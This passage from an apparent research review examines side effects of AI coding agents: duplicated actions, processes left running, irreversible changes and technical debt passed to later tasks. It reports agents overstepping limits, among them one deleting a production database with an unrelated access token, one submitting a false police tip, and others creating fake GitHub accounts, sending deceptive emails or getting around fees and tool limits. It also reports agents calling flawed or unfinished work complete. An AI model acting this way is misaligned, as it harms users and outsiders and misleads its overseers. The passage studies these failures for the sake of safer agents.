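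The choice of model matters a lot for faults that an immediate look-up can settle. Two weaker models duplicated 18% of writes whose reply was lost and 47% of those that returned a misleading error, and the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation that Li's analysis could explain. For requests in transit or delivered twice, it accounted for only 8%, and the rules of the service accounted for 81%.

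The most important rule is whether the service accepts an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service executes a request with a given key at most once, however often it arrives. Li reran four of the models with services that accepted a key on every write. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. The models attached the keys without prompting in nearly every episode.

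Many programs automatically retry failed calls, so software between the model and the service can also create duplicates. When Li added a layer that retried calls this way, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the layer resent requests before the model had seen any error. Another layer guaranteed a check before any retry, but it made duplicates more common with one strong model, GPT-6 Sol, when requests were delayed. The model had sometimes asked a human operator about delayed requests. With the guarantee, it mostly stopped asking and relied on the check, which couldn't detect requests in transit either, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

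Users would seldom hear about any of this. Agents in Li's main experiment created at least one duplicate in 1,279 episodes. In 90% of these they reported the task as completed, and in 80% they also listed no operation as uncertain, though the final report had a field for this. These figures are better evidence of how little users can learn from a final report than of how candid agents are, since an agent whose request was delivered twice saw an ordinary success message and had nothing to flag.

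The rates may also be lower than in everyday use. Li's instructions ended with a sentence asking that each action happen exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a look-up can resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

### Processes that outlive the request

Unlike a duplicate record, a process left running keeps using memory and can keep changing files. Shapira and colleagues gave agents their own virtual machines for two weeks and tested whether ordinary-sounding requests could trap an agent in an endless loop.

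One researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at growing intervals for about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file for signs of going stale, so each check would change the file being checked. Ash avoided looping itself, but it wrote two scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and started both in the background with no stopping condition. It then announced "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version for more files.

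The scheduled job came from a separate request, in which the researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During the exchange, Flux set up the job, which would check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

These are individual cases found by people who were looking for problems, and both agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5. Still, the model wrote the endless scripts even though the software didn't require them, and it could describe their drawbacks when asked. A test just after the announcement would probably have found a fresh timestamp and a working monitor, which is what the researcher had asked for.

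### Leftovers from the software around the model

Other processes keep running regardless of what the model does. A coding agent runs as a tree of processes. Its main program starts a shell, which starts tests, servers and perhaps a browser. If something kills only the main program, the operating system assigns the surviving child processes to a general caretaker process, and they continue with no visible link to the agent that started them.

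Muku (2026), in *MemMux*, reproduced this by shutting down three real Claude Code agents in the middle of their work. A simple launcher that killed only each agent's main process left three processes running and 525 MiB of memory in use. tmux, a standard program for managing several terminal sessions, and MemMux, Muku's own manager for groups of agents, left nothing behind. In simulations, the simple launcher leaked one process per agent, with ten agents leaving 303 MiB in use.

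Whether processes were left running depended on how the sessions were shut down. When Muku let three real sessions finish normally, none of the launchers left any processes running. Muku acknowledges that this result gives no reason to prefer MemMux to tmux on this point.

*Ring-0 by Default* separates the software's effects from the model's more completely. Its experiment on background tasks replaced the model with a fixed script that issued each product's own commands, so any difference had to come from the product. The researchers ran the script five times per product and checked the machine's process list directly, because they had found that a tool's output could be wrong.

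| Product | Stopping a background task | Background processes left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Returns "success" and removes the task from its list, but the process keeps running | Yes |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Stops the task | No |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Lists tasks but has no tool to stop them | Yes |

Five runs is a small sample, and the results apply to particular versions of products that change often. Still, they show why a leftover process is weak evidence that a model was careless. A model could start a test server in Claude Code, use the proper command to stop it and receive confirmation, but the server would still be running. A training penalty for leftover processes would then punish the model for a fault in the product, and might teach it to avoid background servers altogether.

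Responsibility for ending a repeated task can also depend on a setting. Claude Code can repeat a task at fixed intervals or let the model pace the repetition. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the model can end a self-paced loop, while a fixed-interval loop follows the product's timer. Moving the session to the background also moves the loop, which then runs without an open terminal.

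*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes two trials in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, tried to stop a background job and ended its own session instead. The model used a command that kills every process whose command line contains a certain name. Claude Code's own command line contained that name because it included the whole task description. Either a narrower command or a different way of passing in the task would have avoided the accident. Judging what to remove is also difficult, and *RepoClean* (2026) found that agents may keep obsolete code even when told to clean it up.

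### When the running process is what the user asked for

In the cases so far, the process should have ended. But if the user asks the agent to start a web server for a demonstration, the agent has failed if the server isn't running when it finishes. Coding agents need to be able to start servers and leave them running. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), for example, runs development servers in the background and has separate tools for listing them, reading their output and shutting them down.

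The frame condition handles this case, but a simple rule against leftover processes does not. The server belongs to *R*, the requested changes, and the condition applies to everything else. Suppose the agent's first attempt to start the server hung, and the agent then started a second copy at another network address on the same machine. A test that requests a web page from the second copy will pass, even though the first copy is a leftover like the duplicate payment request. A test can catch the extra copy by counting servers, for instance by listing the addresses at which something new is answering. Counting processes would fail a correct run, because a single healthy server may consist of one main process and eight helpers.

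Automatic cleanup can cause problems here. When an agent's main program exits, MemMux ends every process it has recorded under that agent, which would include the requested server. Claude Code leaves background processes running, which was a defect in the earlier comparison but would suit this user well. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system that tracks whether a task has been answered separately from whether its resources have been released, and that keeps any process it couldn't shut down visible. That distinction is right for a server, but a parent agent in this system also stops its children before it exits, so a server meant to stay up would have to belong to something other than the agent that started it.

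A verifier on the agent's own machine can check that a server is still running by requesting a page, but Harbor's separate verifier can't, because it has only copied files. The task's author could ask for a start-up script and run it in the verifier's sandbox, but this would test whether the server can start, not whether the agent left it running.

The researcher had asked Ash for monitoring without saying when it should end, and a monitor that quit after three minutes would have been of little use. Some of what Ash left running was therefore arguably the requested result. Ash's fault was giving the two scripts no end point and never asking whether the researcher wanted permanent monitoring.

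An instruction that includes an end time removes most of the doubt about whether a process should still be running. If the user wants the server up until six o'clock, it should be running at five but not at seven. If the episode ends at five, the verifier can check that the server is running and that the agent has scheduled a shutdown. As with any other scheduled job, it can't check whether the shutdown works, because that happens after the episode ends.

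## Irreversible changes

Someone who notices a forgotten server or a duplicate record can usually stop or delete it in a minute. Other changes are irreversible, meaning that the person affected cannot undo them with the records, rights and time available. Whether a change is irreversible therefore depends on who is affected. If an agent deletes a folder on a shared machine, an administrator with last night's backup can restore it with little trouble. A colleague with no access to the backups has to ask the administrator for help. If the colleague needs a file for a meeting in an hour and a restoration takes a day, the file will not be back in time.

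### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring something exactly in *Can You Undo It?*. The earlier state must be on record in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition, since it can show what a record used to contain without giving anyone the right to change it back.

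The second condition applies to whoever made the change, who may not be the person affected. An agent with administrator rights may be able to undo a deletion that the file's owner can't. None of the three conditions involves time, but the scheme has an optional field for how long an undo remains available.

From these conditions, Waghmare and Sufi derive five classes of action:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
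|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | The actor puts back the recorded state, which no outsider has seen | Committing a change to a project's history, then undoing the commit |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, then deleting it |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab |
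| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to an outsider |

The table example is in R2 because deleting a table can leave a trace. In SQLite, a database program, deleting a table that automatically numbers its rows leaves behind an empty bookkeeping table.

Whether a draft can be recovered after its browser tab is closed depends on what the software has recorded. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a test page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored a draft in a rich-text editor. When the page saved the text locally at every keystroke, all three browsers recovered it.

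The scheme comes with a registry of 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The registry puts 115 of the 203 tools that can change something in R4. These labels are drafts and don't measure what agents do. Sufi reviewed a sample of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, and Sufi moved 30 of them to a higher class. The review was not independent, but it suggests that it is easy to label too many tools "restorable".

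### Messages that people have read and files they have edited

A sender can delete the stored copy of a message, which restores the mailbox, but the recipients still know what the message said, and some may have acted on it. Restoring a backup cannot make them forget it, so the third condition fails as soon as someone reads the message. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to outsiders in R4 even where the software offers a delete button.

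Files have a related problem. If an agent spoils a paragraph on Monday and a colleague adds another on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's copy removes both changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested three recovery procedures on four small text files:

| Procedure | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole earlier file | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
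| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Changed nothing | Changed nothing |
| Merge the original, the agent's version and the current version | Removed only the agent's edit | Changed nothing |

The results were the same for all four files. The cautious procedures protected the colleague's work, but when they changed nothing, the agent's mistake stayed in the file for a person to fix.

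In another test, the agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table along with that row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a verifier that compared the end state with the starting state would count this as a perfect recovery.

### The same email in a different scheme

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes to study whether an agent can still meet a request that the user revises while the agent is working. Reading a file is idempotent, creating a file is reversible, sending an email is compensable, and deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

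The two schemes classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction, which leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the new request. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because nobody can make the recipient unread it. A correction repairs nearly all the harm if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but almost none if it contained a customer's medical records. A verifier that used either scheme would have to read the email to distinguish these cases.

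Zhai and colleagues define a reversible action *a* as one with an inverse, *a*⁻¹, that exactly undoes it. This covers the moment just after the action. Now let a colleague make a change *b* before anyone undoes *a*. If *s* is the original state, the desired result is *b*(*s*), with the colleague's change and without the agent's. Applying the inverse gives

$$a^{-1}(b(a(s)))$$

which equals *b*(*s*) if *a* and *b* would have had the same joint effect in either order. Edits to separate paragraphs satisfy this, while edits to the same line usually don't. Restoring a snapshot always gives *s*, whatever *b* was, and so always discards the colleague's work. An action can therefore be reversible when the agent takes it and stop being so an hour later.

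Zhai and colleagues describe idempotent actions as those that do not modify the world, and they formalize this as the condition that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. The description is correct, but the formula is too broad. Deleting a file also satisfies it, since the second deletion changes nothing, so the formula would include some of the most destructive commands an agent can run.

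The paper's main result is that a conflict between a past action and a new request causes no loss if the action is idempotent and usually little if it is reversible. If the action is compensable, some loss is unavoidable, and if it is irreversible, the agent cannot fully meet the new request. This follows directly from the definitions, as stated in the proof, but it is still a useful reminder that a better model cannot unsend an email. Preventing the problem would require different tools, such as a mail service that holds messages for ten minutes before sending them.

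Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. Their corollary, that a run of *n* actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* with unavoidable costs, goes too far. If R0 and R1 tools count as idempotent or reversible, the registry of 536 tools has a ratio of 0.68, so a run of 100 actions should include on average at least 32 with unavoidable costs. That would hold for an agent that picked its tools at random, but a careful agent with the same tools available could use only the read-only ones.

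### Why a reset makes destruction free

A training system that resets its sandbox meets all three conditions for exact restoration. The snapshot records the full starting state, the system has permission to write it back, and in a sealed sandbox no outsider has seen what the agent did. The developer can therefore undo every action in the sandbox, including commands that would permanently destroy a user's data. If an agent deletes a colleague's only backup in one episode, the reset restores it before the next.

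Suppose one task in twenty needs a certain folder, and an agent deletes that folder during the first of 100 tasks. If the machine kept its state between tasks, the deletion would spoil about five of the remaining 99. With a reset after every task, it would spoil none of them, and the agent could lose reward for the deletion only if the first task's tests need the folder.

However, a reset restores only what the snapshot contains. If the sandbox is connected to the internet, the third condition can fail during the episode, because a reset does not undo a submitted form or a sent message.

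### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's production database, which customers were using. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

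The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, a string that authorises commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for managing web domains. The agent used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

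The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up since that backup was made were still being charged for accounts that no longer existed.

Crane later reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that restoring it took 30 minutes once the company connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). But Crane wrote that he had contacted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later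 Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Crane therefore couldn't access the records for most of that weekend, although they still existed.

The two companies' accounts differ on why. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, replies that the company also kept off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Crane also wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that it was easy to create the broadest kind by mistake. Both say that the agent found a stored token and that the delete command ran immediately, with no further check.

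This one deletion could fall into three different classes. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, so the action was restorable. The same deletion sent as a command had no such delay, and Railway's documentation described it as permanent. In practice, recovery needed Railway's staff and its off-site copies, which puts the deletion in R3. In a thread on Railway's support forum titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer had asked for any restore point from before 13 April after the same command. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If the off-site copies covered that customer too, the data may have been recoverable and the customer may just not have known whom at Railway to ask. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to commands as well.

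The main causes were a mistaken belief and excessive access. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced the command, but this one fits what happened. If the token had been limited to web domains, the same guess would have been harmless. The agent also cited a rule in its instructions against destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks a project's history. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the rule did not literally apply, though it was clearly meant to prevent this kind of damage.

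The reward horizon explains less of this case, because the database was gone in seconds and a verifier with access to the same systems could have detected the loss straight away. A developer could train against this mistake by putting a production database next to the staging one and testing that the production database survives. Only the missed bookings on Saturday came late enough to count as a later consequence. Training with resets may have left the model too ready to delete things, but we can't tell from this case whether that caused the deletion or it was an ordinary error.

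### Effects that a reset leaves in place

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a case. Police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

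Ending the test did not remove the tip, because Anthropic could discard its own environment but only the police could delete the record from theirs. By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, a message to an outsider is irreversible, yet this one did little harm because a spam filter or a person stopped it. The PocketOS deletion was largely recoverable but disrupted small businesses for a weekend. Permanence and harm are separate, and a verifier that measured only one would rank these two cases in the wrong order on the other.

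The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real site, getting around a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Some would be easier to reverse than others. Anthropic could pay an agency the fee that the model avoided, but the agency can't undo the disclosure of data that the model's operators have already received.

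A larger set of form submissions was discovered later. During Anthropic's tests, 20 applications for US visas were filed from Anthropic's side through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when the filings were discovered, so no decisions had yet been based on them.

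Excessive access is the clearest cause of the false tip. The test let a model that was making up its own tasks submit real forms on other people's websites. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to what it calls persistence, where the model works around a restriction that blocks its task. That description fits the avoided fee better than the tip, since nothing was blocking the model when it filled in the form. It is unclear whether the model mistook the police site for a mock-up. Because the tip arose in a test, the reward horizon could have contributed only through earlier training. The model submitted the form during the run, so a check on outgoing forms could have caught it then.

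The same problem could arise during training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic was also searching records from reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access. There, the developer can reset the sandbox after every episode, but the effects on other people's sites accumulate. Anthropic switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour.

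Outside testers have run into the same limit. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on. The model went beyond the simulation and affected real people. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), models in the institute's tests created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users they had contacted. Removing an account restores part of the site, but telling people that an email was deceptive only compensates them after they have read it.

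### No denominator and no comparison group

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. Crane's account describes one deletion and can't show how many similar tasks Cursor finished without trouble. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents, the number of records reviewed and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. If the four kinds of action appeared in a thousand runs, the rate would be 10% if Anthropic had searched ten thousand runs, but 0.01% if it had searched ten million.

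Publicity also distorts the sample. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, whereas an agent that deletes a folder with a good backup makes no news, so harm can look more common than it is. But some harmful cases stay hidden, as the police tip did for nearly twelve weeks, which has the opposite effect. We therefore can't tell from the published cases whether the true rate is higher or lower than it seems.

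The British test is an exception because the total number of runs is known. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 11% to 35%. The testers had also disabled the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and asked it to break into something, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would take such actions while fixing a program or filing expenses.

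Even a precise rate would not establish the cause. To attribute the incidents to the reward horizon, a researcher would need to compare two versions of a model that differed only in how far their training reward reached, on the same tasks and with the same access. Testing the effect of access would require keeping the model fixed and changing the access token. The incidents provide neither comparison, nor one with human engineers, who also sometimes delete the wrong volume.

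## What later coding tasks inherit

For ordinary coding work, researchers can make the comparison that the incidents lack. They give an agent a new task in a saved repository, as an earlier agent left it, and then give the same agent the same task in a repository that human developers prepared. If the agent succeeds less often in the first repository over many tasks, the cause is something it inherited.

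Such experiments measure lost future options, meaning later tasks that no one can still do from the end state. In code, the loss is usually partial. A later change fails or takes more work because of how an agent finished an earlier task. For example, an agent might fix a program that misreads dates by adding a special case for one customer's files, and the tests pass. When someone later asks for a second date format, the next agent has to find the special case and work around it, and it may break something. Programmers call this extra work technical debt, a metaphor that goes back to Ward Cunningham in 1992, in which a quick change is a loan and the later work is the interest.

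*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a small debt of this kind, an outdated line in a file that tells agents how to work in a repository. Correcting the line takes one edit, but every agent that follows it does extra work. In the three cases examined, agents almost always followed an outdated test command, followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs, and never followed an outdated code location. They still reached the right place in 130 of the 133 runs where they took the wrong path, so a benchmark that recorded only success would not have revealed the problem. Most of them searched the repository until they found what they needed and left the line uncorrected for the next agent.

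### Why a clean start hides the cost

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks start every task from code that the project's developers wrote. Later tasks don't include the agent's changes, even when they come from the same project. This is true whether the grader checks only a patch or the state of the whole machine. An agent could therefore make every repository slightly harder to change without lowering its score.

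Running tasks in a chain makes the agent build on its own earlier work, but it doesn't isolate how that work affects later success. If success falls from 60% on the first task to 40% on the third, the third task may just be harder. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that evolve in stages, success at the next stage was 47.6 points higher after a passed stage than after a failed one. Some of that gap must come from hard projects, where agents would fail both stages from any starting point.

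*ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of successive bugs in one repository, gets closer. It re-tests each later bug from a perfect earlier state and counts a "chain error" if the agent succeeds there but fails in the sequence. Agents' results vary between runs, so some of these errors will be bad luck, and the benchmark doesn't offset them by counting cases where the agent fails from the perfect state but succeeds in the sequence.

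### One task, two histories

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count both the cases where an agent's changes make later maintenance harder and the cases where they make it easier. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 chains of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. They call each chain an episode, although it involves three separate agent runs.

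Before accepting a chain of tasks, they applied the developers' own patches in order and checked that the tests for earlier tasks kept passing, except for tests that a later patch deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails during the experiment, it is therefore because of something the agent did or left undone.

The agent then attempts each second and third task twice. One attempt starts from the developers' patches for the preceding tasks, and the other from the agent's own changes. The instruction, model, limits and hidden tests are the same, and each attempt is a new session with no memory of earlier ones. If *Y*ᴬ is the result (1 or 0) from the agent's history and *Y*ᴰ the result from the developers' history, the effect is the average difference

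$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y^A - Y^D]$$

Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own history (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and they did worse in all ten combinations of system and model. The first task in each chain is a control because both attempts start from identical code, and the difference there was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

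Pan and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, which requires the new tests and all the earlier ones to pass. Success then fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a loss of 14.0 points. To find the source, they split the pairs by the condition of the code that the agent had inherited from itself:

| Code inherited from the agent's own history | Pairs | Change in solving the new task | Change when earlier tests must also pass |
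|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes them, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

The 21.9-point loss partly reflects how the strict measure counts failures. If the inherited code already fails an earlier test, the next agent can succeed on this measure only by repairing a fault it hasn't been told about, and it can't run the test that would reveal the fault. It did so in 1.9% of such cases. The 7.6-point loss is more informative because it comes from a measure that required the agent only to solve the new task.

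A case from python_unidiff, a library for reading patches, shows how a fault from one task can cause failure in the next. An agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its code split the text in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text as well. The same agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it found its faulty splitting method, reused it and failed again.

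Some inherited failures are not faults of this sort. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, some of which may have occurred only because the agent chose a different interface from the one the developers used. The loss on the new task was still 4.4 points when the inherited code ran but behaved incorrectly.

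The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues also removed the few next tasks that the agent's earlier change had already solved, and some they couldn't check. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents scored 2.7 points higher on the strict measure when they started from their own history (interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that the debt lies in failing tests, not in code that is harder to work with.

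That is a fair reading of the strict measure, but the interval for solving the new task alone runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so the code itself could still cause a modest penalty. The developers' typical patch also changed only 17 lines in one file, so a poor design had little chance to cause trouble two tasks later.

### When both versions pass the tests

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reported a less reassuring result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their method, CodeThread, turns a benchmark task into two steps. First, they delete the bodies of certain functions in a repository and have an agent rewrite them from a description. They keep only the attempts that pass every test of existing behaviour without solving the benchmark's original problem. An agent then works on that problem twice, once with the agent-written functions in place and once with the human originals.

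The tests covered four models on tasks from four benchmarks. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where changes often span several files. In four of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, agent code did at least as well as human code, though two of these rest on only 16 tasks. Across the 406 tasks common to all four models, the drop averaged about 5.5 points, ranging from zero for GPT-5 to nearly 10 for GLM 4.7.

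Across all their runs, the two starting points gave different outcomes in 454 cases, and the human version won 64% of them, which is too lopsided to be luck. Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would win. Standard measures of the first step's complexity and length did not predict this, but differences in how the functions handled bad input and errors did. When the agent's version differed from the human one in this respect, the odds of a human win were 1.83 times as high.

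For instance, one human-written function rejected a call with two lists, while the agent's replacement accepted it and returned a result. No existing test covered this case. In the second step, the agent edited a different function, and the code failed a test that required the call to be rejected.

A language model judged the failures and attributed 54 of 262, or 21%, to such differences. Their true share is probably higher. If luck alone would have produced about as many human wins as agent wins, it would account for roughly 160 of the 292 human wins, and the 54 attributed cases would be about two fifths of the remaining 130. This estimate is rough, since some of the agent's wins may also have had causes other than luck.

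### Why the two experiments disagree

Patel and colleagues kept only first steps that passed the existing tests. Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage under a similar condition, but Patel and colleagues found one of about 5.5 points. Several differences in design could explain the discrepancy.

The most likely explanation is that "passing" covers different things in SWE-Maintain and CodeThread. SWE-Maintain has tests for the change the agent has just made, while CodeThread relies on the project's existing tests for the deleted functions. Those tests may have missed a lot, as the example with two lists shows. If so, part of CodeThread's "maintainability" gap consists of ordinary bugs that nobody had yet tested for.

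The agent's task also differed, and rebuilding whole functions from a description gives it more chances to depart from the original than a 17-line fix does. CodeThread's second step always depends on the first, whereas 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks are independent of the earlier ones. CodeThread also covers ten programming languages and uses older models. It includes refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), for which the average drop was 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A direct check would be to write thorough tests for CodeThread's first steps, discard the steps that fail them, and see how much of the gap remains.

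Both experiments measured only the next agent's success, so they don't show whether human maintainers find agent code harder to change. *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with professional and other developers, offers a hint that they might not. The two participants who added the most code with AI help also scored highest on a measure of how easily people can understand code. However, larger programs still take more work to maintain.

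### Programs that agents build from nothing

Longer chains leave more time for a bad design to matter. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts an agent in an empty folder with a specification, then extends the specification two to seven times. One problem begins with a search tool for Python code. The second version must also handle JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into every part of the tool can pass the first set of tests but then have to rewrite the tool. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and the agent sees neither the tests nor the later stages in advance.

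None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5, the best of them, passed all the new tests at 28.1% of stages, but passed both the new and earlier tests at only 14.8%. This gap is consistent with SWE-Maintain's finding that old failures tend to stay in the code.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They give each function a "mass", which is its cyclomatic complexity (CC, a count of the independent paths through it) multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Structural erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

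$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{\text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 in total. The large function has half the program's mass, so erosion is 0.5. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 extended its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, copying the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing one shared helper.

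Erosion rose as the problem progressed in 77% of agents' attempts. It averaged 0.68 across agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-written Python projects. Growth rates are less comparable, because one stage of the problem adds a whole feature, while one step in a human project's history may change a few lines.

The data offer little evidence that eroded code makes the next stage fail. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.02) and a weak one with its cost (0.17). Program length predicted cost much better (0.50).

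An experiment with prompts also suggests that erosion wasn't holding the agent back. When GPT-5.5 was told to avoid sprawling functions and needless code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages with all tests passing also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and each stage cost 11% more. The prompt also discouraged unusual defensive checks, which may have made the agent fail some tests of error handling, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of erosion.

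In all three studies, then, conventional measures of code quality poorly predict whether the next agent will fail. SlopCodeBench cannot show whether agent code is worse to inherit than human code, because no agent starts a stage from a human solution.

The studies also report very different increases in cost, but they make different comparisons. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. That compares a small early program with a large late one, and a human program would also have grown. In SWE-Maintain, agents that solved a task from both histories used only about 3% more tokens when they started from their own. SWE-Maintain compares the same task in two versions of the same project, so its figure is the better estimate of debt. However, it leaves out every task that the agent failed from either history, and the most expensive debt may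 be in those tasks.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) suggests that earlier work can also make later tasks easier. At one point in its long sequences, agents needed about 17% fewer turns than on the same work in isolation, because they already knew the code. As technical debt accumulated, rework increased the effort.

### Work that only looks finished

An agent may also inherit an unfinished attempt at its own task. A user might return the next day to work that an agent declared complete, or one agent in a team might build on another's output. In SWE-Residual, Li and colleagues recreate this situation with 198 saved end states in which an earlier agent submitted its work as complete but failed the hidden tests. The next agent gets the original request and the machine or repository as the earlier agent left it. Nobody tells it that an earlier attempt exists or that it failed.

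Most of the states come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks. The median DeepSWE state already passes 98.4% of the hidden tests, so one might expect a head start. All five models did far worse than on the same tasks from a clean repository:

| Model | Success from a clean start | Success from inherited work | Loss in points | Failed runs that ended with the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
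| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 78.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 76.8% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 88.2% |
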